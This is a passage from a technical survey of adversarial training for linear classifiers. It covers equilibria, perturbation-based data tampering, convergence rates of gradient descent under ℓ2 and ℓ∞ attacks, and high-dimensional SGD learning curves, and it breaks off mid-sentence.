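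Every refit is less robust than the classifier trained without perturbations. Averaging the refits doesn't remove the weak feature, because the feature's average weight is 0.2, the same as in clean training.

Balcan and colleagues show that the weights never converge on data with one feature that matches the label with probability p and many weak features with strengths below ε/2, provided there are enough weak features and λ is large enough. Under these conditions, the weak features keep a fixed share of the squared weight in every round, so their weights can't flip sign by smaller and smaller amounts and settle at zero.

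Their synthetic experiment has 2,000 weak features with mean and standard deviation 0.01, a budget of 0.02 and p = 0.7. The adversarially trained classifier had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy throughout. If each weak feature has a weight of 1, their sum averages 20 in the correct direction on clean data and −20 under attack, with a standard deviation of only 0.45. The theorem doesn't cover these settings, because its upper limit on p is negative at the experiment's λ = 0.01. Non-convergence therefore seems to occur in more settings than the theorem covers.

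### The equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve alone. The usual existence theorems don't cover this game, since the attacker maximises a function that is convex in the perturbation. Balcan and colleagues construct an equilibrium directly:

1. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full ε towards the other class, but shifts a non-robust feature only by its own strength, so that both class means land on zero.
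2. The non-robust features now have no strength, and the best response gives them zero weight.
3. With zero weight on a feature, every shift in it does equal damage, so the attacker has no reason to change either.

They also prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. The equilibrium is robust in this sense, but this doesn't guarantee high accuracy under attack. If every feature is non-robust, the classifier is w = 0. The definition of robustness also depends only on the class means, so a feature whose class means are 2.1ε apart counts as robust even if an attacker can make the two class distributions overlap almost completely.

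The equilibrium shift does less damage than the worst-case perturbation to any classifier that uses the weak feature, but it does the most damage of any perturbation fixed before the classifier is trained. For strengths (1, 0.1) and ε = 0.3, a full attack changes the strengths to (0.7, −0.2), and a refitted classifier exploits the −0.2. The equilibrium attack changes them to (0.7, 0), so a refitted classifier gains nothing from the weak feature.

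Minimising the robust loss directly, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training, also gives non-robust features zero weight, as the feature threshold implies. In the synthetic experiment, it reached 70% accuracy with and without an attack, which is the accuracy attainable with the one reliable feature.

For broader families of classifiers, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both players may randomise. The linear game has an equilibrium even without randomisation. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) argues that such equilibrium analyses cover only toy models with static players, but that a similar mechanism occurs in deep networks, where the trainer wrongly fits non-robust features.

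### Gradient steps between attacks

Ordinary adversarial training recomputes the attack after each gradient step, which keeps the swings small. Under the linear loss with step size 0.1, a weak weight with a = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 stays between −0.02 and 0.04, compared with −0.4 and 0.8 for the refits under the logistic loss. The swings are smaller because a small step moves the weight only a little way toward the minimum for the old perturbation before the attack changes direction, whereas a refit goes all the way there.

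The time spent on each side of zero matters too. As the previous section found, the weak weight is positive for a share (ε + a)/(2ε) of the steps. The average shift over the cycle, in the direction of the label, is therefore

−ε·(ε + a)/(2ε) + ε·(ε − a)/(2ε) = −a,

exactly the shift that the attacker chooses at equilibrium. No single step uses this shift, but small steps average over many attacks and so respond to it. Full refits alternate evenly between the two signs in the example above, and their average shift is zero.

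If the defender takes K gradient steps per attack with the linear loss, they add up to one step of size Kη, so the weak weight swings K times as far. With other losses, the swings stop growing once K is large enough for the defender to finish refitting before the next attack.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits 0 and 1 with ε = 64/255. By default they took five gradient steps per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20% for adversarial training and 80% for direct minimisation of the robust loss. With one step per attack, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Compared with one step, adversarial training's robust accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. With one step, the attack and the gradient use the same weights, so both methods compute the same update. The algebra therefore predicts the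 match at one step, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising.

### Perturbations from a proxy model

Fixed perturbations are also useful for theory because the data don't change during training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* fits one classifier to clean data, attacks it once, and fits a second classifier to the perturbed data to determine whether the second relies more on a spurious feature. Such a feature usually accompanies the label but doesn't define it, like the background in photographs of land birds and water birds.

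In the two-feature model, the core feature is Gaussian with mean yμ₁. The spurious feature has mean yμ₂ with probability ζ and −yμ₂ otherwise. Each feature may be a vector, with covariance Σ₁ or Σ₂, and M_n = μ_nᵀΣ_n⁻¹μ_n measures how well it separates its two clusters. The attack subtracts εyδ₁ and εyδ₂. The most accurate linear classifier on the perturbed data then has the weights

Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − εδ₁) and Σ₂⁻¹(cμ₂ − εδ₂),

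where the number c solves the fixed-point equation

c = tanh(½·ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − φ(c)),

φ(c) = (M₁ − 2εn₁ − cεn₂ + ε²n₃)(cM₂ − εn₂) / (M₁ + c²M₂ − 2εn₁ − 2cεn₂ + ε²n₃).

The logarithm raises c when the spurious feature agrees with the label more often, and φ corrects for what both features already contribute to the score. The three extra terms, which the paper calls bias terms, come from the attack. They are n₁ = μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁ and n₂ = μ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂, which measure how far the shift points along each feature's class difference, and n₃ = δ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁ + δ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂, which measures its size relative to the noise. At ε = 0 they drop out and c takes its clean value. (The printed theorem has the clean value in two places in φ where the paper's own derivation gives c.)

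On clean test data, accuracy in a subgroup is

½·[1 + erf((M₁ − εn₁ + g(cM₂ − εn₂)) / √(2D))],

where D is the denominator of φ, g is 1 if the spurious feature agrees with the label, and g is −1 if it conflicts. (This too follows the derivation, since the printed formula misplaces two factors.) For one-dimensional features with μ₁ = μ₂ = 1, variance 1, ζ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, solving the equations gives:

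| Training data | Spurious weight ÷ core weight | Accuracy, feature agrees | Accuracy, feature conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.36 | 90.0% | 72.7% |
| ℓ∞ perturbations | 0.27 | 89.0% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2 perturbations | 0.51 | 91.0% | 67.1% |

The ℓ2 budget is √2 times larger than the ℓ∞ budget, following the paper's rule for comparing the norms. The two attacks have different effects because of the feature strengths. The core feature starts at 1 and the spurious feature at (2ζ − 1)·μ₂ = 0.6. The ℓ∞ attack subtracts 0.3 from both, which removes a larger fraction of the spurious feature. The ℓ2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, so it mostly weakens the core feature.

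The ℓ∞ attack does harm when the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature. With μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.95, the core feature's strength falls from 1 to 0.7 and the spurious feature's from 1.8 to 1.5, and accuracy on the conflicting subgroup drops from 28% to 8%. The paper's own calculations show the same pattern at the much smaller budget of 0.01. Perturbations in either norm can hurt when the spurious feature is easier to separate and strongly correlated with the label, while ℓ∞ perturbations can help when the correlation is weaker or the core feature is easier to separate.

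Experiments on synthetic data agreed with these calculations, including runs that recomputed the perturbation at every step. For the ℓ∞ norm, this is a weak test of the proxy because fixed and recomputed perturbations are identical if both weights stay positive, and the signs rarely change with a budget this small. The two methods would differ for a spurious feature with strength below ε. A fixed perturbation reverses the feature's sign, while a recomputed one removes its weight.

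### Perturbations that lower the loss

Someone who publishes photographs may want to stop others from training on them. They can make the photographs "unlearnable" by adding small perturbations that cause a classifier trained on them to fail on clean data. Some methods use perturbations that lower the loss. For a linear classifier with weights v, the perturbation that lowers the loss most is +εy·sgn(v), which changes the strengths from a_i to a_i + ε·sgn(v_i).

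In the worked example with v = w, this shift raises the score margin from 1.05 to 1.5, and the logistic slope falls from 0.259 to 0.182, so the example counts for less. Its input is now yx′ = (1.3, 0.4), which makes the step (0.237, 0.073). Compared with training on clean data, the strong feature's weight grows more slowly and the weak feature's weight grows almost three times as fast. The reweighting term is now negative, and the perturbation pushes each weight away from zero by 0.055 instead of shrinking it.

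With many features, the perturbation can dominate what the classifier learns. Suppose one useful feature has strength 1, another 1,000 have strength 0, all have variance 1, and ε = 0.3. The perturbation gives each of the 1,000 useless features a strength of magnitude 0.3, with its sign set by v. Starting from zero weights, one expected step of size 0.1 under the logistic loss raises the average margin on the perturbed data to 4.6, where the slope of the loss is about 0.01. The gradient has nearly vanished, but the useful feature's weight is only 0.065. Accuracy is almost perfect on the perturbed data and about 55% on clean data.

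A fixed shift that raises the loss can work as well as one that lowers it, since the classifier can learn the label from −εy·sgn(v) as easily as from +εy·sgn(v). *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) in effect uses a fixed shift that raises the loss. Liu, Chen and Zhang train a linear classifier on the clean images, find a perturbation from which it can predict the label, and subtract that perturbation from the image. A second term in their objective, with a tenth of the total weight, makes the classifier's prediction on the altered image uninformative. With two classes, the first term alone would reproduce the fixed ℓ∞ attack on v.

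The method took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images had 12.8% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 92.1% after clean training. To check what the network had learned, Liu and colleagues added perturbations from random training images to clean test images. The network predicted the perturbation's label 96.4% of the time.

Protection fails if part of the training set is clean. For a perturbed fraction α, Liu and colleagues assume that the average gradients on the clean and perturbed parts are orthogonal. One step of size η then changes the clean loss, to first order, by

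−η(1 − α)·‖∇L_c‖²,

where L_c is the average loss on the clean part. The perturbed examples neither help nor hinder. With 40% of CIFAR-10 clean, the clean images alone gave 88.6% accuracy, and adding the perturbed ones made almost no difference. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) names this dependence on perturbing the whole dataset as the main weakness of existing methods, and also notes their lack of formal guarantees.

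The clean and perturbed gradients are only approximately orthogonal, and a small cosine between them isn't enough for the formula to hold. In the example with 1,001 features, their cosine at zero weights is 0.14, but the perturbed gradient is so long that its effect on the clean loss per unit of η is 1.3 times that of the clean gradient. The perturbed examples stop mattering only after the first step, when their slopes drop sharply.

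### Adversarial training on tampered data

A defender who receives tampered data can still use adversarial training, computing a new attack at every step. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) recommends this because it reduces the model's reliance on the weak features that the tampering exploits. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* proves for a linear model that whether this defense works depends on the direction of the tampering.

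Both results follow from the feature threshold when the third party and the defender have the same budget. With a = (1, 0.1) and ε = 0.3, loss-raising tampering changes the strengths to (0.7, −0.2). Soft-thresholding by 0.3 then gives (0.4, 0), which has the same direction as the robust classifier for untouched data. In general, a weak feature of strength η stays below the threshold if |η − ε| ≤ ε, and a strong feature of strength 1 stays above it if 1 − ε > ε. Together, these inequalities are the paper's conditions, η/2 ≤ ε < 1/2.

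Tampering that lowers the loss raises the strengths from (1, 0.1) to (1.3, 0.4). Soft-thresholding returns them to their original values, so adversarial training only undoes the tampering and leaves the defender with the ordinary, non-robust classifier.

Deep networks can recover accuracy with a smaller defender's budget than the feature threshold would require for a linear classifier. Liu and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255, then used PGD adversarial training on the perturbed images. With a defender's budget of 2/255, clean test accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 88.3% for the same training on untampered images. With a budget of 8/255, it was 79.3%, compared with 80.6%.

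## Convergence theorems for separable data

If the defender recomputes the perturbations at every step, gradient descent runs on the robust loss, and several theorems describe what it converges to and how fast. They apply to linearly separable datasets, in which some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Let γ be the largest geometric margin that any weight vector achieves on the dataset, in the Euclidean norm unless another is named, and let the max-margin direction u be the unit vector that achieves it. The classifiers have no intercept, the attacks are exact, and z = yx.

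### Clean gradient descent

On separable data, the logistic and exponential losses have no minimum, because scaling up a correct weight vector always lowers them. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction can converge. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction converges to u, and that the error after t steps shrinks like 1/ln t.

Convergence is slow because the loss slope shrinks as w grows. Suppose w already points along u. The closest examples have score margin γ‖w‖, so under the exponential loss each step lengthens w by an amount proportional to e^(−γ‖w‖), and the length grows only like (ln t)/γ. On almost all datasets the part of w perpendicular to u stays bounded, so the error in the direction is a bounded quantity divided by ln t. Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

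Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, use a dataset with a single example to show how bad this can get. The example is x = (1, 0) with label +1, and training starts from w = (0, k). The clean gradient never changes the second weight, so the first has to outgrow it at a logarithmic pace. A geometric margin of β requires a first weight of kβ/√(1 − β²), and at step size 1 the number of steps is roughly the exponential of that. With k = 10 and β = 0.9 it is about 930 million. (The bound they state, exp(k/(1 − β)), is too high. For k = 1 and β = 0.5 it exceeds 7, yet the margin passes 0.5 at the second step.)

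With the same start and step size, an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.9 cuts this to 13 steps. The attacked example stays misclassified until the geometric margin reaches 0.9, so its logistic slope stays above ½ until then. Meanwhile, the shrinkage term reduces the misplaced second weight from 10 to 2.6. The bad start matters because from w = 0 the first clean step would already point in the right direction.

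### Gradient steps on adversarial examples

Charles and colleagues prove that the speed-up holds for any separable dataset when ε is smaller than γ. Their argument is easiest to follow for the Perceptron, which uses the loss max(0, −m) and so updates the weights only on misclassified examples. The data are scaled so that no input is longer than 1, training starts from w = 0, and each example is attacked under an ℓ2 budget before it is checked.

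1. If the attacked margin m′ is zero or negative, the update adds z − εw/‖w‖ to the weights.
2. This raises w·u by at least γ − ε, because z·u is at least γ and the unit vector w/‖w‖ has a component of at most 1 along u.
3. It raises ‖w‖² by at most (1 + ε)². The squared length of the update is at most that, and the cross term is 2m′, which isn't positive.
4. After k updates, w·u is at least k(γ − ε) and ‖w‖ is at most √k·(1 + ε). Since w·u can't exceed ‖w‖, k is at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))².

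At w = 0, the update is z itself, which satisfies the same bounds. Once the updates stop, every example has a geometric margin of at least ε. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, there are at most 25 updates. Increasing ε to 0.4 guarantees a larger margin but raises the limit to 196 updates.

The logistic loss never stops producing updates, so the corresponding theorem bounds the robust loss instead. For a first step of size 1 followed by a sufficiently small constant step size η, the average robust loss after t steps is at most

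1/t + (1/4 + ln²t/(γ − ε)²) / (η(t − 1)).

This rate of ln²t/t is faster than the general 1/√t guarantee for non-smooth losses. The ℓ2 robust loss has its only kink at w = 0, and the Perceptron argument shows that the weights soon move away from that point and stay away.

A small enough robust loss guarantees a margin. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, so if the average robust loss over n examples is below (ln 2)/n, the classifier gets every attacked example right. The number of steps needed to reach this loss is polynomial in n and 1/(γ − ε). Charles and colleagues prove a similar result for SGD, which holds with high probability for the average of the weight vectors over the run.

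These guarantees are loose. For 100 examples with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the logistic bound takes about 1.7 million steps to fall below (ln 2)/100, compared with 25 updates for the Perceptron. The theorem shows that the number of steps is polynomial, but it doesn't help much in predicting how long a particular run will take.

### Refitting on every adversarial example so far

The refits in the previous section trained on only the latest perturbed data, which let the classifier swing back and forth. Charles and colleagues show that keeping all the earlier adversarial examples in the training set isn't enough to fix this if the refit may return any classifier that separates the accumulated data.

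Their dataset has two examples, γv with label +1 and −γv with label −1, where v is a unit vector in d dimensions. Suppose each refit returns a unit vector w_t that is nearly perpendicular to v and has only a small margin β. The attack then adds the example γv − εw_t. A later classifier w_s still separates this example if

γ·w_s·v > ε·w_s·w_t,

which holds whenever w_s and w_t are close enough to perpendicular. In high dimensions there is room for exponentially many vectors whose pairwise angles are all close to 90°. The refits can work through them one at a time, fitting all the data perfectly in every round while the margin stays at β. The number of rounds can be as large as

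½·exp(C(d − 1)β²/(γ + β)²)

for some constant C.

This is a worst case over the solver's choices. A support vector machine would return v in the first round, with the full margin γ. Perfect accuracy on the adversarial examples doesn't determine the margin, so a margin guarantee has to come from how the solver selects among the classifiers that fit. Gradient descent reaches a large margin slowly on clean data and much faster on attacked data.

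### The signal along the max-margin direction

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, turn step 2 of the Perceptron argument into a statement about the full gradient. They use the exponential loss, whose slope equals the loss itself. Under an ℓ2 budget ε below γ, the descent direction of the average robust loss L_rob satisfies

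−∇L_rob(w)·u ≥ (γ − ε)·L_rob(w).

To prove it, write the descent direction as an average over the n examples:

−∇L_rob(w) = (1/n)·Σ e^(−m_i′)·(z_i − εw/‖w‖).

In the product with u, each z_i contributes at least γ, since u classifies every example with at least that margin. The shrinkage vector has length ε, so it subtracts at most ε, and each bracket contributes at least γ − ε. The average of the factors e^(−m_i′) is L_rob, so the product is at least (γ − ε)L_rob. At w = 0, the first step is clean, so the bound holds with γ in place of γ − ε. For the logistic loss, the average slope replaces L_rob.

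So every gradient step increases the weights' component along u, whatever their current direction, and the increase is largest when the robust loss is large. The shrinkage term can slow this increase but can't reverse it while ε is below γ.

Li and colleagues then show that the perpendicular part of w stays below a constant K if the examples closest to the max-margin boundary span the whole feature space. An ℓ2 attack can't increase it, because the attack's shrinkage term points towards zero. The direction of w therefore converges to u, as in clean training, which makes sense because u is already the direction most robust to ℓ2 perturbations.

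Under the exponential loss, an attack leaves the examples' relative weights unchanged. ℓ2 adversarial training is then clean gradient descent with a step size that grows with the length of w, plus a term that changes only that length.

### Budgets just below the margin

The larger steps lengthen the weight vector faster. When w points along u, the smallest attacked margin is (γ − ε)‖w‖, and by the same reasoning as in clean training, ‖w‖ grows like (ln t)/(γ − ε). With γ = 1 and ε = 0.9, the weight vector eventually becomes ten times as long as in clean training, so the bound K/‖w‖ on the directional error is correspondingly smaller. For a fixed ε, the error still falls only like 1/ln t.

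The much faster rate of about 1/√T in Li and colleagues comes from choosing the budget to suit the planned number of steps T. Their lower bound on the length of the weights is

‖w_T‖ ≥ ln(ηT(γ − ε)² / (C·ln²T)) / (γ − ε),

where C depends on the dataset. If γ − ε is proportional to (ln T)/√T, with a large enough constant, the logarithm in the numerator becomes a positive constant and ‖w_T‖ grows like √T/ln T. Dividing the bounded perpendicular part by this length gives a directional error of order (ln T)/√T. (The printed choice of ε is slightly too close to γ, which leaves the lower bound at zero or below. Multiplying (γ − ε)² by e in the version with ln²T repairs it.)

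This rate has drawbacks that a comparison with clean training can obscure. With a gap this small, (γ − ε)‖w_T‖ is only about 1 according to the bound, so the theorem no longer shows that the robust loss goes to zero. The clean loss is smaller by a factor of e^(−ε‖w_T‖) and becomes tiny. The defender also has to know γ to within roughly 1/√T before training, and if the chosen ε exceeds γ, the weights stop growing.

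Li and colleagues note that Nacson and colleagues (2019) reached a similarly fast rate on clean data, without an attack, by dividing each gradient by its length. This also keeps the steps from shrinking as the loss falls.

### A different direction under ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attack replaces w/‖w‖₂ in the shrinkage term with sgn(w), which is generally not parallel to w. It therefore turns the weights as well as shortening them, and it changes where they end up. The limit is the robust max-margin direction u_ε, the unit vector that maximises

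min over i of (z_i·u) − ε‖u‖₁.

This maximum, denoted γ_ε, is positive whenever ε is smaller than γ_∞, the largest geometric margin in the ℓ∞ norm. The same direction solves a support vector problem in which a cube of half-width ε surrounds each example and the classifier must correctly classify every point in every cube: minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to z_i·w ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖₁. Li and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising the margin on the original data under a mixture of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of w.

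For a dataset with one example, u_ε is the soft-thresholded example, rescaled to length 1. If z = (1, 0.5), clean training approaches the direction of z, 26.6° from the first axis. With ε = 0.3, the limit is proportional to (0.7, 0.2), at 15.9°, and from ε = 0.5 it is (1, 0). The feature threshold from the analysis of average updates therefore also applies to the limit of training. With several examples, the closest ones jointly determine the direction, and no such simple rule holds for each feature.

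The proof of progress carries over almost unchanged. The product of u_ε with sgn(w) is at most ‖u_ε‖₁, so each attacked example contributes at least γ_ε. Li and colleagues obtain a slower rate than under ℓ2 attacks, with a distance between the two directions of order 1/√(ln t). Their result requires step sizes that are exponentially small in the square root of the number of features.

A weaker attack also changes the direction to which training converges. If PGD starts from the clean input and takes too few steps to use the full budget ε, the limit is the robust max-margin direction for the smaller budget that PGD does use.

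### Budgets above the margin

When ε exceeds the largest geometric margin in the attack's norm, no weight vector can classify every attacked example correctly. For any w, some example has a score margin of at most γ‖w‖∗, with γ now measured in that norm. Its attacked margin is at most −(ε − γ)‖w‖∗, and the average exponential loss is at least

(1/n)·exp((ε − γ)‖w‖∗).

Long weight vectors therefore have a large loss, and the robust loss has a finite minimiser ŵ. Li and colleagues prove that ŵ also minimises the clean exponential loss plus an explicit penalty λ‖w‖∗. To see why, set the gradient of the robust loss to zero. The factor e^(ε‖ŵ‖∗) is common to all the examples and cancels, leaving the optimality condition of the penalised problem with

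λ = ε × the average clean loss at ŵ.

(The formula in their appendix keeps the cancelled factor by mistake.)

A dataset of ten examples with a single feature, nine with z = 1 and one with z = 0.2, has γ = 0.2. At ε = 0.5, the average robust loss for positive w is 0.9e^(−0.5w) + 0.1e^(0.3w), which is smallest at w = 3.39. The average clean loss at this weight is 0.081, so adding the penalty λ|w| to the clean loss, with λ = 0.081ε ≈ 0.041, gives the same minimiser. The attack keeps shrinking the weight because the example with z = 0.2 can never reach a geometric margin of ε. At any budget below 0.2, the weight would instead grow forever.

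The cancellation happens only with the exponential loss. With the logistic loss, an attack changes the examples' relative weights. The robust loss still has a finite minimiser, but it will generally differ from the minimiser of the clean loss plus a plain norm penalty.

When classes overlap, the loss usually has a finite minimiser even without an attack. The theorems about directions don't apply to overlapping classes, or to separable data when the perturbation budget is too large. In both cases the end point of training depends on all the examples, including those far from the boundary.

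### Any constant step size

The ℓ∞ result requires step sizes far smaller than those used in practice. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice remove this restriction for logistic regression. They prove that gradient descent from w = 0 converges to the robust max-margin direction with any constant step size, and that the distance to that direction falls at least as fast as (ln ln t)/(ln t), up to a constant factor.

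Large steps can overshoot, but they can't undo progress along u_ε, because every step adds at least ηγ_ε times the sum of the slopes in that direction. The component of w along u_ε after t steps is therefore at least

(1/γ_ε)·ln(1 + ηγ_ε²t/2).

As this component grows, the slopes shrink, and so do the steps. Feng and Paudice show that the sum of the squared step lengths is finite, however large η is. They then compare the run with a reference path close to u_ε. Convexity limits how far the run can move from this path, and the perpendicular part of w grows no faster than ln ln t.

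A two-point dataset shows that this rate can't be improved in general. Both examples have label +1, with x₁ = (1/2, 1/4), x₂ = (1/2, 1/2) and ε = 1/4. Clean training would converge to the direction of x₁, about (0.89, 0.45). Under attack, the run goes as follows:

1. The first step starts from zero weights and makes both weights positive. The attack from then on moves the examples to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), neither of which can lower a weight, so both weights stay positive.
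2. The attacked margins are w₁/4 for the first example and (w₁ + w₂)/4 for the second. Both examples pull on the first weight, but only the second pulls on w₂.
3. The slope of the first example is about e^(−w₁/4). This makes e^(w₁/4) grow in proportion to t, so w₁ is about 4 ln t.
4. The slope of the second example is about e^(−w₁/4)·e^(−w₂/4), which makes e^(w₂/4) grow by an amount proportional to 1/t per step. These increments add up to something proportional to ln t, so w₂ is about 4 ln ln t.

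The limit is (1, 0), but w₂/w₁ shrinks only like (ln ln t)/(ln t). That expression is 0.28 after a thousand steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.12 after a trillion. A defender who stopped training at any realistic time would find a clearly positive weight on a feature to which the limit gives zero weight.

The example depends on the coincidence that the two attacked examples have exactly the same margin along (1, 0), although the first alone is enough to determine the limit. If the first feature of x₂ is 0.6 instead of 0.5, its slope falls like t^(−1.4). The increments to w₂ then have a finite sum, so w₂ stays bounded and the error falls like 1/ln t. The ln ln t factor is therefore a worst case, but the ln t in the denominator also appears for ordinary datasets.

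### No uniform rate for the loss

The same theorem implies that the robust loss on each robustly separable dataset falls roughly like 1/t. The constant factor depends on the dataset, and Feng and Paudice prove that no single bound covers all such datasets. For any ℓ∞ budget ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size.

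The dataset consists of a single positive example with one strong feature and a huge number of weak ones:

x = (2, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² weak features.

Its Euclidean length is √5 for every T. The weak features are much smaller than the budget, so the robust max-margin direction gives them zero weight, and γ_ε = 2 − ε does not change as T grows. Training still has to settle the weak weights. They start at zero, become slightly positive after the first step, and then jump back and forth across zero, as the single weak weight did in the earlier linear-loss example.

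Take ε = 1 and T = 100, which gives q = 40,000 and 1.6 billion weak features, each equal to 0.000025. With step size 1, the first steps are:

| Step | Each weak weight | Weak features' part of the attacked margin | Strong feature's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000125 | −20,000 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.99996 | −1.6 billion | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0000625 | −100,000 | 3 |
| 4 | −0.99991 | −1.6 billion | 4 |

Each weak feature's weight has little effect alone, but these weights all move together, and the attacker gains from the absolute value of every one. The strong feature can't offset this within 100 steps. A much smaller step size reduces the swings but also slows learning of the strong feature. At η = 0.00005, the weak features lower the margin by only 1 after the first step, but the strong feature adds at most 0.005 in 100 steps, so the loss can't fall noticeably below its starting value of ln 2.

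Therefore, no choice of step size avoids the problem. In the small-step case, the proof bounds the loss from below by ln(1 + ε/192). At ε = 1 this is 0.005, under 1% of the starting loss, so the theorem rules out a uniform rate but doesn't show that the loss must stay high. The construction also needs 16T⁴ weak features, far more than real data would have unless T is small.

On the same dataset, the robust loss goes up infinitely often. By contrast, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that the clean logistic loss eventually falls at every step, even with a large constant step size, and that a step size proportional to T can bring it down to roughly 1/T² after T steps. Feng and Paudice point out that the increases under attack also happen between weight vectors where the robust loss is differentiable, so the choice of subgradient at zero doesn't explain them.

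None of this contradicts the uniform ln²t/t rate of Charles and colleagues, which is for ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 shrinkage vector has length ε in any number of dimensions, while the ℓ∞ vector ε·sgn(w) has length ε√d when no weight is zero. Nor does it contradict the ℓ∞ bound of Li and colleagues, whose step sizes are so small in high dimensions that the bound gives no useful guarantee by step T.

### Other optimisers and linear networks

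The ℓ1 norm in the definition of u_ε comes from the attack, and the Euclidean norm comes from gradient descent. Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) had shown that, on clean data, steepest descent in another norm maximises the margin defined by that norm. Changing the optimiser's norm may therefore change which classifier adversarial training converges to, as well as how fast it converges.

Feng and Paudice relate their theorem to three later results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Faster margin maximization rates for generic and adversarially robust optimization methods*, obtained faster rates for the robust margin with methods other than gradient descent, but their analysis doesn't extend to ℓ∞ attacks. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The price of implicit bias in adversarially robust generalization*, and Lyu and Zhu (2025), in *Analyzing the implicit bias of adversarial training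 from a generalized margin perspective*, extended the theory to other linear networks and training dynamics. Li and colleagues had listed deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them, as an open problem. The score of such a network is still linear in the input, so the exact attack is unchanged, but a gradient step on the layers changes their product differently from a step on a single weight vector. Tsilivis and colleagues analyze the limit of infinitely small steps, and Lyu and Zhu use steps that are exponentially small in the dimension, so neither result covers the large constant step sizes in Feng and Paudice's theorem.

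## Learning curves in high dimension and error with few samples

Convergence theorems describe the margin on one fixed dataset. They don't give the error on new inputs or partway through a run. We can calculate both if the examples come from a known distribution. With many features, the randomness of individual steps averages out, so a single curve describes almost every run.

### A deterministic learning curve

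Sabelli analyses streaming SGD, which draws a new example at every step. The inputs come from two Gaussian classes whose covariance matrices share the same principal directions. The defender applies the exact worst-case perturbation to each example under an ℓ2 budget ε and takes a step of size η/d, where d is the number of features. One unit of time is d steps, so a run of length t uses td examples.

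A single step changes a quantity such as ‖w‖² by order 1/d, with a predictable part and a random part. Over d steps, the predictable parts add up to order 1, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave a total of order 1/√d. A system of ordinary differential equations describes the predictable parts. For each principal direction, it tracks how much weight lies along it and how well that weight aligns with the class means and, in regression, with the true weights.

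Sabelli proves that the robust risk (the expected robust loss on new data) stays close to the solution of these equations over any fixed length of time. The gap is at most a constant times d^(−c), for any c below ½, with probability approaching 1. The guarantee holds only until the run reaches a kink in the loss.

### Least squares as ridge regression with changing settings

The equations simplify most for linear regression without label noise. The inputs have mean zero and covariance K, and the target is w*·x for some fixed true weights w*. Let R be half the mean squared residual on clean data. The robust gradient takes four steps:

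1. The residual e = (w − w*)·x is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2R, so |e| averages √(2/π)·√(2R).
2. The worst-case squared loss is ½(|e| + ε‖w‖)², as in Ribeiro and colleagues' formula.
3. Its average is the robust risk, R + ε√(2/π)·‖w‖·√(2R) + ½ε²‖w‖².
4. The gradient of √(2R) is ∇R/√(2R), and the gradient of ‖w‖ is w/‖w‖. Writing ρ = ‖w‖/√(2R), the gradient of the robust risk is

(1 + ε√(2/π)·ρ)·∇R + (ε² + ε√(2/π)/ρ)·w.

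This agrees with Sabelli's formula, which uses X for the weights and δ for the budget. The extra multiple of ∇R is the average reweighting term, and the multiple of w is the average shrinkage term.

Ridge regression adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the squared loss, which adds λw to the gradient. The robust gradient therefore equals a ridge gradient with two settings that depend on ρ. The learning rate is M times its nominal value, and the penalty strength is λ, where

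M = 1 + ε√(2/π)·ρ and λ = (ε² + ε√(2/π)/ρ)/M.

For ε = 0.3, independent features of variance 1 and a true weight vector of length 1, the settings change as follows when w grows from 0 towards w*:

| Weights | ρ | Rate multiplier M | Ridge strength λ | Largest η that still reduces the distance to w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1w* | 0.11 | 1.03 | 2.19 | 1.47 |
| 0.5w* | 1 | 1.24 | 0.27 | 1.16 |
| 0.9w* | 9 | 3.15 | 0.037 | 0.33 |
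| 0.99w* | 99 | 24.7 | 0.004 | 0.033 |

Early in training, the attack acts mainly as a strong ridge penalty. Once the fit is good, it acts mainly as a higher learning rate, because each attacked residual stays at least ε‖w‖ no matter how small the clean residual becomes.

The average step matches ridge regression exactly, but the noise around it does not. Part of the noise is proportional to ε²‖w‖², and this part is only 2/π as large in SGD on the ridge problem with the same changing settings. Sabelli bounds the resulting difference between the two learning curves by a constant times ε², and the curves nearly coincide in simulations.

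### Constant learning rates

In clean least squares without label noise, every residual is zero at w*, so the steps shrink to zero as the weights approach it. When the features have variance 1, any constant learning rate η below 2 brings the weights steadily closer to w*. Under attack, the residuals are not all zero at the optimum, so the steps don't shrink to zero there.

Let w_rob be the minimiser of the robust risk R_rob, and let v be the average variance of the features. In the high-dimensional limit, the squared distance from w to w_rob changes per unit of time by

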